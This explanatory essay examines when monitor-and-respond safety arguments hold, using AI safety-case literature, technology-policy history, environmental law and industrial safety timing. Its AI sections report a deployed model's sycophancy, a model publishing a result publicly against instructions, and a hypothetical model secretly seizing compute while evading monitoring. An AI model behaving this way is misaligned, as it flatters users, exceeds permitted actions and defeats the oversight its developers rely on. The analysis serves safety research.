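# Recoverability as a precondition for monitor-and-respond safety arguments

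## What a monitor-and-respond argument claims

A monitor-and-respond argument claims that a system is safe enough to use because, although failures may happen, people will detect and correct them early enough to keep the harm acceptable. Drug regulators reason this way when they collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale, as do software companies when they withdraw faulty updates. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same argument for models whose faults they cannot fully predict. The argument depends on recoverability, which requires that a failure develop slowly enough for people to respond, give signs they can read, do damage they can undo, and leave their means of correction intact.

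### Safety cases and hazards

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation often write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. The arguments connect the objectives to evidence such as test results, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise,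 so an unsupported premise counts against the developer.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators moved from checking compliance with rules to setting goals, and left operators to argue that their own methods met them. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little good evidence that safety cases work, and that a case can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft drew attention to that danger.

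A safety case usually starts from a list of hazards. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as a corroded pipe full of toxic gas. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) distinguishes the hazard from the hazardous event, such as the pipe bursting, and from the risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. If the plant needs the gas, they make a burst less likely or its consequences milder.

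All of that work is done before anything goes wrong, and most of it requires someone to have thought of the pipe. Nobody can design out an unidentified hazard. A response starts after the failure has begun, as when a sensor detects gas, an alarm sounds, and an operator closes a valve. Safety engineers generally prefer prevention, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) acknowledge in *Deployment Corrections* before arguing for preparing responses as well.

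### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the monitor-and-respond argument has five premises.

1. A failure will begin small.
2. Someone will notice it.
3. Someone with the power to intervene will act in time.
4. The action will stop the failure.
5. People can restore what the failure destroyed.

Conclusion: the total harm will stay within an acceptable bound.

The premises depend on one another. Noticing a problem achieves nothing if the person who notices cannot intervene, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes about AI monitoring in particular. The first four premises limit how much damage occurs, while premise 5 makes that damage temporary. An argument can do without premise 5 if the loss before the stop is small enough to accept permanently, which depends on how fast harm builds up and how long the response takes.

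The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on identifying specific hazards. Restoring last week's version of a program removes whatever fault this week's version introduced, even if no engineer ever identifies it. This is a large advantage for AI, because testing before release misses problems. O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons: the tests are immature, the range of uses is enormous, some dangers arise only when a model interacts with other systems, and a deceptive model might behave well until the tests are over. Users also find ways to make a model more capable months after its release.

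Some inputs cause catastrophic misbehaviour but are too rare to turn up in testing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call these "black swans" in *Safety Cases* (2024). Suppose one conversation in ten million triggers a fault. A test of 100,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it, but in a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day, the fault will occur about ten times daily. Short tests also miss harms that build up slowly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives emotional dependency and the loss of skills as examples, and proposes continuous monitoring modelled on drug-safety surveillance to find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes more generally that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers need monitoring as well as testing, and the ability to pause or roll back.

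### A case where it worked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and spent two days watching early use. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted roughly five days.

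Testing before release had missed the update's sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no deployment test measured sycophancy. Monitoring after release caught the problem, as it is supposed to in a monitor-and-respond argument.

Each premise had some support. The harm built up over many conversations rather than all at once, although ChatGPT's audience was always large, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put it at 500 million people a week. Flattery is easy to see, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the rollback. OpenAI had people watching who could order a rollback. It also controlled access to the model and still had the old version, so the remedy reached everyone.

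Premise 5 is weaker because, although OpenAI restored the software, a rollback doesn't help a person who has already acted on bad advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI accepted that such conversations can cause distress. The argument succeeded here mainly because the harm before the rollback seemed tolerable, and much less because anyone reversed that harm.

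OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o and had been discussing it for some time, but it had no test for it. Some of its expert testers reported before launch that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

### The objection, and four conditions

A monitor-and-respond argument is attractive because the developer does not have to identify the hazard. The central objection is that every premise still makes a claim about the failure, and when the failure is unidentified, the developer has usually assumed that claim without evidence. For a known hazard such as pipe corrosion, engineers can measure how fast the pipe corrodes and compare that with the time between inspections. For an unknown hazard, they have no equivalent rate to measure. A developer can still prove facts about its own operations, such as that staff are on duty at night or that a rollback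 worked in last month's drill, but these do not establish that a rollback can fix the next failure. Nor does a clean record, since *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an absence of recorded harm may come from limited use, incomplete reporting or luck.

Four conditions state what the failure has to be like for the premises to hold.

- It is gradual if it develops slowly compared with the time people need to detect it, decide and act. This is a ratio. A fault that takes a year to become dangerous is fast if inspectors come every two years.
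- It is observable if it produces signs that the available monitoring will pick up, and that people will interpret correctly, while action still helps.
- It is reversible if people can undo it and restore what was lost. Stopping the failure does not meet this condition, and neither does compensating the victims.
- It leaves the means of correction intact if the tools, staff and authority that people would use against it still function once it has begun.

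Gradualness supports premises 1 and 3, and observability supports premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 both need working means of correction, and premise 5 is reversibility. It is less clear whether anyone can tell in advance which of these conditions an unknown hazard will meet.

### How AI proposals use monitoring and correction

The most detailed AI version of the argument is the incident-response framework that O'Brien and colleagues published at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed its four stages from cybersecurity. In preparation, a developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds that trigger a response, decides who has authority to act, and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. In monitoring and analysis, the developer regularly tests the released model, watches its inputs and outputs, and sorts real incidents from false alarms.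 In execution, the developer alerts the authorities, contains the incident, and repairs its cause. In recovery and follow-up, the developer decides whether to restore service and revises its plans based on what happened. Possible corrections include blocking a single user, limiting the rate of use or particular features, and shutting the model down.

O'Brien and colleagues recognise all four conditions, but they present them as challenges to manage and do not require a developer to show that they hold. On speed, they cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault, and they recommend automatic shutdowns like those in nuclear plants. They accept that attackers or models may evade monitoring, and that some social harms may never register as incidents. They write that containment has failed if a user has already circulated the design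 of a pathogen. Their framework covers only models to which the developer controls access, so it does not work once outsiders hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether the developer published them or someone stole them. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead companies to rely too heavily on corrections after release.

One of their invented scenarios shows how much the outcome depends on details. A model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain computing power, and for an hour about 15 per cent of replies are irrelevant. People see only a tenth of those directly. An automatic limit cuts off most users when unsatisfactory replies reach 3 per cent. If the limit counts all replies, the first hour's figure is at most 1.5 per cent, so the limit trips only when the share of irrelevant replies doubles to 30 per cent. Staff diagnose the problem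 by 5 a.m. and shut the model down without waking the chief executive. They succeed because the failure took hours, the replies were visibly wrong, and the model did not interfere with the shutdown. If it had sent plausible answers, the count of unsatisfactory replies would have stayed low.

Practice lagged behind this proposal. Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. A year later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quoted a company policy under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and objected that the policy did not explain when an update would be necessary. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more precise rule, which defines an incident as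 any event that weakens a claim in the case the developer made before release, and requires the developer to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. This is an improvement because it ties monitoring to the original argument, but the 24 hours begin at discovery, so the rule does not limit how long a failure can go undetected.

In the literature on AI safety cases, monitoring mostly plays a supporting part. Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The scope of their sketch includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, with no time limit for the reply. Clymer and colleagues also expect evidence that the means of correction will survive. When a developer relies on monitoring to contain a capable model, they want a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to show that neither users nor the model can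 evade the controls, though this covers only the attacks the red team thinks of. Elsewhere, they consider the worry that new software tools will make a model more dangerous. They let a developer answer it by promising to monitor progress and reassess, which works only if the progress is gradual.

Feakins and colleagues object to the general approach of justifying a system at release and monitoring it afterwards. They argue that in established safety engineering, the case begins before development and continues until the system is retired, so monitoring adds to a record of careful design choices and does not have to make up for their absence. A related weakness is organisational, since premise 3 assumes that someone will still be willing to act. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the case under review acknowledges that economic incentives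 could erode oversight, but includes no organisational commitment to prevent it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, reports that its members' methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models are still experimental, and that developers currently rely more on measures applied after deployment. Research on these measures is thin in places. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), for example, leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

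OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* comes closest to stating the first condition. It defends releasing models step by step on the ground that AI progress is continuous, so lessons from each system apply to the next. The company accepts that this reasoning would not apply if progress came in one sudden jump. However, continuous progress between systems does not make individual failures gradual, since a model only slightly more capable than its predecessor can still fail in seconds.

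The company's experience in 2026 also shows that a developer can stop a model without being able to undo what it did. During limited internal use, a new model built for long tasks published a result on a public website, although it had been told to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, paused access to the model, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. But other participants in the same public contest had already seen the result, and a series of later record-setting entries built on it, so OpenAI could not take it back. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model.

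## Earlier statements of the conditions in technology policy and environmental law

Long before AI developers relied on monitoring and correction, writers on technology policy asked how a society should handle harms that nobody can predict. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge proposed choosing technologies that people can still change once the harms appear. Environmental courts later turned a similar idea into a legal test that a project's developer must satisfy before starting work.

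### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This happens because the technology becomes entrenched as firms, workers and customers arrange their affairs around it. For example, a suburb built without shops relies on its residents having cars.

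Collingridge wanted decision-makers to judge a technology by how well it would tolerate their mistakes, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He used several related criteria for this.

- Corrigibility is the ease with which people can correct a specific error.
- Controllability concerns how effectively, cheaply and quickly people can change the direction of the whole technology. The price of remedying a mistaken decision is its control cost.
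- Flexibility is the range of options that a decision leaves open.
- Insensitivity to error means that people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and that making it costs little more than choosing correctly would have.

Suppose a government wrongly forecasts that electricity demand will rise by 1,000 megawatts over ten years. If it orders one large power station that takes ten years to build, it may have spent most of the money before the error is clear. If it plans twenty 50-megawatt stations and builds two a year, it can stop after two years with only a fifth of the capacity built, but it gives up the large station's economies of scale. Collingridge thought planners undervalued that exchange. He studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle as examples of inflexible technologies.

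Collingridge also described one way an error can stay hidden, which he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage build for a high forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast then seems to have been right. An expert's authority can also hide an error. Genus and Stirling cite a scientist who had so much authority over lead research in the 1930s that his findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

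Planners can check several of these criteria without knowing what will go wrong, because construction time, unit size and capital cost are all measurable in advance. However, the criteria mainly measure how hard a decision is to reverse, and reversing the decision may not undo the harm. A government can close a small chemical works in a day, but the solvent that leaked into the groundwater will still be there. Insensitivity to error does take the consequences of a mistake into account, but planners cannot estimate those consequences for an unknown hazard.

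### Wildavsky, Goodin and the limits of trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more optimistic case for learning from mistakes. In a letter titled *Trial Without Error*, written within days of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He developed the argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which compares anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He holds that resilience is usually better.

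His reasoning is partly about information. According to the summary in Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, very many people in a decentralised society take small, unfamiliar risks. Some are harmed, and everyone else learns where the hazards are. Central rules that forbid these risks also prevent the learning. They may move a risk to people with no experience of it, and people who never face small dangers become less able to cope with large ones.

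The political philosopher Robert Goodin objected to this kind of reasoning in 1980, in writing about nuclear power. He argued that trial and error is appropriate only if the errors are small, because otherwise learning from them does too much harm, and if people can recognise them promptly and correct them. But he warned that the health effects of radiation may appear too late for anyone to revise the procedures. These conditions are close to gradualness, observability and reversibility.

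Wildavsky answered that trial and error keeps errors small, because people accept minor dangers to avoid major ones. If regulators must know beforehand that a trial is harmless, they can permit no trials, and even the slightest chance of an irreversible disaster will outweigh every benefit. This reply is good when trials are small and separate, as when one farmer tries a new seed, but much weaker when the smallest useful trial is already large or when one error can spread to everyone.

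Wildavsky himself accepted in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that if a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe, people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The two sides therefore agree that some errors should be prevented rather than learned from, but they disagree about how common those errors are and who has to show that a particular technology could produce one.

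Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, examined how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and two threats to the atmosphere. They identified four features that make trial and error unreliable for environmental risks. A single trial may expose the whole planet. Some damage is irreversible or nearly so, such as the contamination of an aquifer that takes centuries to regenerate. Feedback can take decades, as it did with the insecticide DDT. There may also be too many sources of danger to watch, with more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use. They found no catastrophe in the United States and a better regulatory process than they had expected, having begun the study expecting to find that regulation had failed.

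Soon after farmers began spraying inorganic insecticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly followed the advice. The error was visible and local, it hurt people who had a reason to complain, and the remedy was easy to adopt.

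A few early tests raised concern about damage to the soil, but more reassuring results got wider publicity, and higher crop yields seemed to settle the matter. By the 1920s some orchard soils held 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and new trees struggled to survive. Some rice fields in the Mississippi Valley still produced poor crops in the 1980s because of old arsenic. The same kind of product had caused another error that people could correct within a couple of decades, but the damage to the soil outlasted the farmers who caused it.

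Morone and Woodhouse concluded that slow feedback had delayed learning about pesticides but had not prevented it. They also admitted that the ecosystem had so far been "more forgiving than reasonably might be expected", and a regulator cannot rely on that. Learning from error is only one of the five strategies they describe. The others are protecting against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing in advance and setting priorities.

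Edward Woodhouse later listed what a society needs if it is to learn from error. Problems need time to appear, as with the asbestos workers who took some twenty years to develop lung cancer. Someone must have the money, access and expertise to collect the data, and must explain the findings to the people affected while those people can still use the information. The people affected need a place to negotiate with whoever is in charge before the technology has so much momentum that change looks impossible. Those in charge also need a reason to negotiate.

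Woodhouse concluded that the more trials a society runs at once, the less attention each one gets. When manufacturers proposed several thousand new chemicals a year, the small staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency could give each one only weeks or months of scrutiny, when several years of one person's work would have been appropriate. Haste can also remove the chance to learn altogether, as when companies designed and sold 1,000-megawatt reactors before they had experience operating smaller ones.

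### Adaptive management and the King Salmon test

Environmental lawyers call the regulated form of this approach adaptive management. An authority lets an activity begin while its effects are uncertain, monitors those effects against a fixed goal, and adjusts or stops the activity in response to the results. In a 2010 case about a limestone quarry, the Australian judge Brian Preston stressed that adaptive management differs from a "suck it and see" approach because the goal is set in advance and the monitoring has to show with statistical confidence whether the operator is meeting it.

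The Supreme Court of New Zealand gave the fullest statement of when the approach is acceptable in *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014). The company had applied to build nine salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds. Salmon turn their feed into waste that adds nitrogen to the water, and nitrogen makes algae grow. The Board of Inquiry that heard the application accepted that it would be an ecological disaster if the Sounds became eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients). The company had modelled water quality at the initial feed levels, but not at the maximum levels it was seeking, which were almost twice as high. The Board called this an "astonishing gap". It refused five farms, for several reasons, and approved four under detailed conditions. Sustain Our Sounds, a local group, appealed. By the time of the judgment, a related case had ruled out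 one of the four sites, leaving three.

New Zealand's coastal policy required a precautionary approach where effects were uncertain and possibly serious, so the court had to decide when adaptive management counts as precaution. As a threshold, it required enough evidence to give reasonable assurance that the approach would reduce the uncertainty sufficiently and manage the remaining risk. A developer's promise to monitor and respond was therefore not enough by itself. The evidence met the threshold in this case because the modelling of the initial levels was cautious and most of the experts thought a eutrophic shift unlikely.

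Once a case passes the threshold, an authority must choose between adaptive management and a ban that lasts until more is known. The court said the choice depends on the gravity of the risk, the importance of the activity, the degree of uncertainty, and how far adaptive management would reduce the risk and uncertainty. It called the last of these the vital part of the test, and assessed it using four factors that the Board had taken from earlier cases.

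1. There will be good baseline information about the environment.
2. The conditions provide for effective monitoring, using appropriate indicators.
3. Thresholds trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging.
4. The operator can remedy the effects before they become irreversible.

All the experts agreed that the baseline was poor. The court said that it would normally expect baseline information before adaptive management began. It accepted the plan because the company could not put any structure in the water until it had one or two years of monitoring data and the local council had approved the resulting report. If the results were bad, the council could stop the project before any fish arrived.

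An independent person would write the monitoring reports, a panel of experts would review them, and the council would approve them. Numerical limits for water quality did not yet exist, and one expert wanted three years of data before setting any because nutrient levels in the Sounds naturally vary so much. The Board therefore set written objectives that the later limits would have to meet.

The Board saw that a eutrophic shift could not serve as the threshold for action, because by then the disaster would have happened, so it required action on a significant movement towards one. The company would then have to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish. It could increase the feed only in steps, after three years at each level without a significant rise in enrichment. At the Waitata farm the feed could go from 3,000 to 6,000 tonnes a year in steps of at most 1,000, so reaching the ceiling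 would take at least nine years. In effect, the conditions limited the increase in feed to a pace that the monitoring could keep up with, which is a way to make a failure gradual when nobody knows how fast it would otherwise develop.

Reversibility had the weakest support. One independent expert thought that enrichment of the Sounds might be difficult to reverse. An expert called by the company expected the fast-moving water to return the area to its previous state soon after the farms closed. The Board never explicitly decided between them. The Supreme Court treated a finding of reversibility as implicit in the Board's acceptance of the conditions. That was a generous reading on the factor that matters most if the others fail.

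The court was also generous about whether the means of correction would work. When Sustain Our Sounds doubted that the monitoring and remedies would be effective in practice, the court answered that the Board made no error of law by relying on proper implementation. The consents ran for 35 years, partly because a 20-year term would have cut the company's return by a quarter. The Board granted the longer term even though it admitted that the wider effects were more uncertain beyond 20 years. It relied on the council's power to review the conditions, but Collingridge's entrenchment begins with this kind of investment, which makes later correction expensive.

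The appeal failed because the law allowed appeals only on legal questions. The judges asked whether the Board was entitled to find the four factors satisfied. They held that it was, given that the missing information would arrive before the farms were stocked and before the feed increased. They did not themselves find that the farms were safe.

They said that even "a small remaining risk of annihilation of an endangered species" may rule out the approach, while a larger risk of less serious consequences may leave room for it. On this view, good monitoring does not make up for a loss that nobody can repair.

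### Seabed mining

The same court considered a harder proposal in 2021, in *Trans-Tasman Resources v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board*. The company wanted to dig up as much as 50 million tonnes of iron-bearing sand a year from the seabed off Taranaki, extract the ore on a ship, and return most of the sediment to the sea. A committee of New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority had granted consent on its chair's tie-breaking vote. The law was stricter than in the salmon case. It barred adaptive management for such discharges and required the committee to favour caution where information was uncertain.

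The Supreme Court upheld the decision to quash the consent, partly because the committee knew too little about the area's seabirds and marine mammals to be confident that its conditions would protect them. The case shows that when a legislature removes the option of starting first and learning later, gaps in knowledge count against the developer at once. Because the court based its judgment on the statute, the case does not show that seabed mining always fails the King Salmon factors.

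Opponents of deep-ocean mining argue that it fails all four factors. The main target is nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal that lie several kilometres down on the Pacific floor. Baseline information is poor because biologists have not described most of the animal species that live there. Monitoring is difficult because mining stirs up clouds of sediment that drift beyond the site. Regulators have little basis for setting thresholds because they don't know how much sediment these animals can tolerate. The most serious objection concerns remedy. Some animals live attached to the nodules, which grow by only millimetres in a million years, so mining removes a habitat that will not return on any human timescale.

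Mining companies and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, disagree. The authority requires contractors to collect baseline data before they apply to mine, and it has closed large areas of the Pacific nodule fields to mining. It also relies on comparing mined areas with untouched reference zones. Companies argue that they can begin with trials, track the sediment with sensors, and slow or halt the collecting machines if the effects exceed their predictions. They add that the metals are needed for batteries and that mining them on land destroys forests, both of which affect how important seabed mining is.

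These are reasonable answers on baseline, monitoring and thresholds, provided that the trials stay small until the results are in. They do not meet the remedy factor for the mined ground. Closed areas may save a species from extinction, and halting the machines limits the loss, but neither restores the habitat already destroyed. Supporters of mining therefore have to argue that this permanent loss is small enough to accept.

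## How much harm occurs before a response takes effect

A failure is gradual only if the harm stays acceptable for longer than the response latency, which is the time from the start of the failure to the moment a correction takes effect. A developer can make this more likely by slowing the failure, as the stepped feed increases were meant to do at the Marlborough salmon farms, or by responding faster.

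### Adding up the harm

Response latency has four parts.

- Detection lasts from the start of the failure until a person or a device recognises it.
- Decision lasts until someone with authority, or a preset rule, selects a response.
- Action is the time needed to carry out the response.
- Effect is the delay between the action and the end of the harm, such as the seconds a motor keeps spinning after an operator cuts the power.

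OpenAI took five days to withdraw its sycophantic update to ChatGPT. Detection took about three of those days and the rollback about one, so a quicker decision would have saved only hours.

The total harm is the harm rate summed over the latency, plus whatever people cannot undo afterwards:

H = ∫₀ᴸ h(t) dt + D

Here h(t) is the harm rate at time t, L is the response latency, and D is the loss that continues after the correction, such as damage from arsenic left in orchard soils.

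This calculation leaves out D for now and assumes that a failure starts by doing 1 unit of harm a day. If the rate stays constant, the total harm over a latency of L days is L units. If the rate doubles every d days, the total is (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693. The exponent L/d is the number of doublings during the latency, and it largely determines the total.

| Harm rate | Harm with a 10-day latency | Harm with a 5-day latency | Longest latency that keeps harm to 100 units |
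|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 5 | 100 days |
| Doubles every 10 days | about 14 | about 6 | about 30 days |
| Doubles every day | about 1,476 | about 45 | about 6 days |

Halving the latency halves the harm when the rate is constant, but removes 97 per cent of it when the rate doubles daily. If the response to the fastest failure takes 11 days instead of the planned 10, the harm rises from about 1,476 units to about 2,953. Raising the limit on tolerable harm from 100 units to 200 allows only one more day to respond.

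The two growing failures also look alike at first. After one day the slower one has done 1.0 units of harm and the faster one 1.4, a difference that ordinary noise could easily hide. Little harm early on is therefore weak evidence that a failure is gradual.

Harm stops doubling once a fault has reached every user or every machine, so the formula overstates the harm of a long delay. It also poorly describes failures like that of a corroding pipe, which may do no harm for years and then burst. In such a case it is useful to compare the response latency with the time left before the burst, and engineers have made that comparison into a rule.

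### Process safety time

Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries, call the time available for a response the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. *The Importance of Time*, from the electronic component maker Analog Devices, quotes a stricter definition from another part of IEC 61508, in which the period ends at the deadline for completing the action that prevents the event.

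The stricter version is better for a safety argument. If a car is one second away from a wall and needs two seconds to stop, the driver has already passed the point of no return, the moment after which no available action prevents the harm.

Detection and reaction together must take less than the process safety time. For a machine that tests itself, IEC 61508 calculates this combined time as the interval between tests plus the time needed to reach a safe state. Suppose a self-test runs every 10 seconds and the machine takes 2 seconds to stop. A fault that begins just after one test may continue for 12 seconds, so a process safety time of 11 seconds is too short, even though the average response time is only 7 seconds. Analog Devices also cites a standard for industrial networks under which measured response times serve only as a plausibility check on a worst-case calculation. A successful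 rollback drill at an AI company has the same limitation, because it measures one response, while the safety argument depends on the longest possible one.

Engineers can sometimes make time for a response by detecting the hazard farther away. Machine-safety standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot's scanner and brakes together take half a second to stop it, a person approaching it covers 0.8 metres, so the scanner has to trigger when the person is farther away than that, with a further allowance for the robot's own movement.

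In a chemical plant, engineers calculate how long an operator has to respond to an alarm by dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the danger point by the rate at which the process approaches that point. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, applied this method to a distillation column in the design of a para-xylene plant. The column normally ran at a pressure of 0.6 bar, the alarm sounded at 0.9, and the design limit was 5.3. If the pressure rose by 0.44 bar a minute, for example, the operator would have ten minutes.

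Akintoye and Harrow then simulated the plant, because real processes do not change at a steady rate. They closed a valve above the column and watched the pressure rise, cut off the refrigerant that cooled the gas going to a compressor, and stopped the feed so that the liquid level fell. An operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and industry guidance allows at least 20 to 30 minutes for this. All three simulated failures reached the danger point well before that time had passed. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as an effective layer of protection in these cases. Plants install automatic shutdowns as well as alarms because a shutdown does not need this minimum time.

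The plant example and much of industrial practice measure latency from the moment a reading reaches the alarm setting. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a note on automatic shutdown functions, does so explicitly because it may be impossible to determine when the original failure began. This is reasonable when engineers know that a pressure gauge's reading will cross the threshold, but it would be misleading for an AI system, where the longest part of the latency may come before anything triggers an alarm.

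Dearden also examines the common rule of thumb that a shutdown should take less than half the process safety time. The margin allows for ageing, since valves stick and deposits slow sensors. It is enough for ten years if the response time grows by about 7 per cent a year, compounded. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary, because an electrical switch may hardly slow while a valve in dirty service may slow a lot, and recommends measuring the growth during periodic tests. A response that depends on people can also deteriorate, as experienced staff leave or become used to false alarms, so measuring its response time only at launch is not enough.

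ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, uses a similar quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The minimum matters because a steering fault that is harmless for ten seconds on an empty straight road may cause a collision within one second on a bend. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that the standard requires engineers to divide the interval appropriately but gives very little guidance on how.

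The end of the interval is also hard to determine. Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on judgement to decide when the situation has become hazardous. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers introduce a fault, measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time for each hazard. This makes the measurement repeatable, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

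An AI developer cannot calculate a process safety time for a hazard it has not identified, but it can work backwards from its response time to find how fast a failure could grow before harm exceeded a set limit. Suppose the response takes 10 days and the limit is 100 units of harm. A failure that starts at 1 unit a day and doubles every two days would do about 89 units of harm in that time, which is within the limit, but one that doubles every day would exceed it. The growth rate of the next failure remains unknown, but the developer has replaced a general assurance with a stated assumption that a reviewer can dispute.

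### Delayed neutrons

Nuclear reactors are a clear case of a system that people can control only because part of it is slow. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which split other nuclei. If every 1,000 neutrons in one generation lead to 1,001 in the next, the power rises. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge almost the instant a nucleus splits. In a typical water-cooled reactor, a prompt neutron lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it.

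If all neutrons were prompt, there would be about 10,000 generations a second, each 0.1 per cent larger than the one before. The power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for an operator or a motor-driven control rod to respond.

About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed. They come from the radioactive decay of fragments left by the split, and emerge on average about 13 seconds later. This small share largely determines the average neutron lifetime, because 0.65 per cent of 13 seconds is about 0.085 seconds, more than 800 times the life of a prompt neutron. With delayed neutrons included, power that grows by 0.1 per cent per generation takes more than a minute to rise by a factor of 2.7. A fuller calculation, which treats fast-decaying and slow-decaying fragments separately, gives slightly under a minute, which still leaves operators and control systems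 time to act.

The protection lasts only while the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. In a reactor where 1,000 neutrons lead to 1,001, only about 994 of the 1,001 are prompt, so the reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons. If 1,000 lead to 1,008, about 1,001 are prompt, which is enough to sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. The reactor is then called prompt critical, and its power rises by a factor of 2.7 in less than a tenth of a second. Even below that threshold, when 1,000 neutrons lead to 1,003, the same rise takes only about seven seconds.

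A reactor's power can therefore rise gradually in one condition and far too fast for a response in another, even though the two conditions differ by less than 1 per cent. Years of smooth operation below the threshold would not reveal how quickly power rises once the reactor crosses it. Designers avoid the danger because they know the threshold from physics and can limit how far any control rod movement takes the reactor towards it. Some research reactors cross it on purpose. Their fuel is built so that heating slows the chain reaction, which ends the burst in a fraction of a second without anyone intervening. When a failure is too fast for a response, the remaining option is a built-in limit of this kind.

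### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, the trading firm that O'Brien and colleagues cite, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the events of 1 August 2012 to a fault in the firm's automated order router and put the loss at more than $460 million, slightly above the $440 million that O'Brien and colleagues give (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

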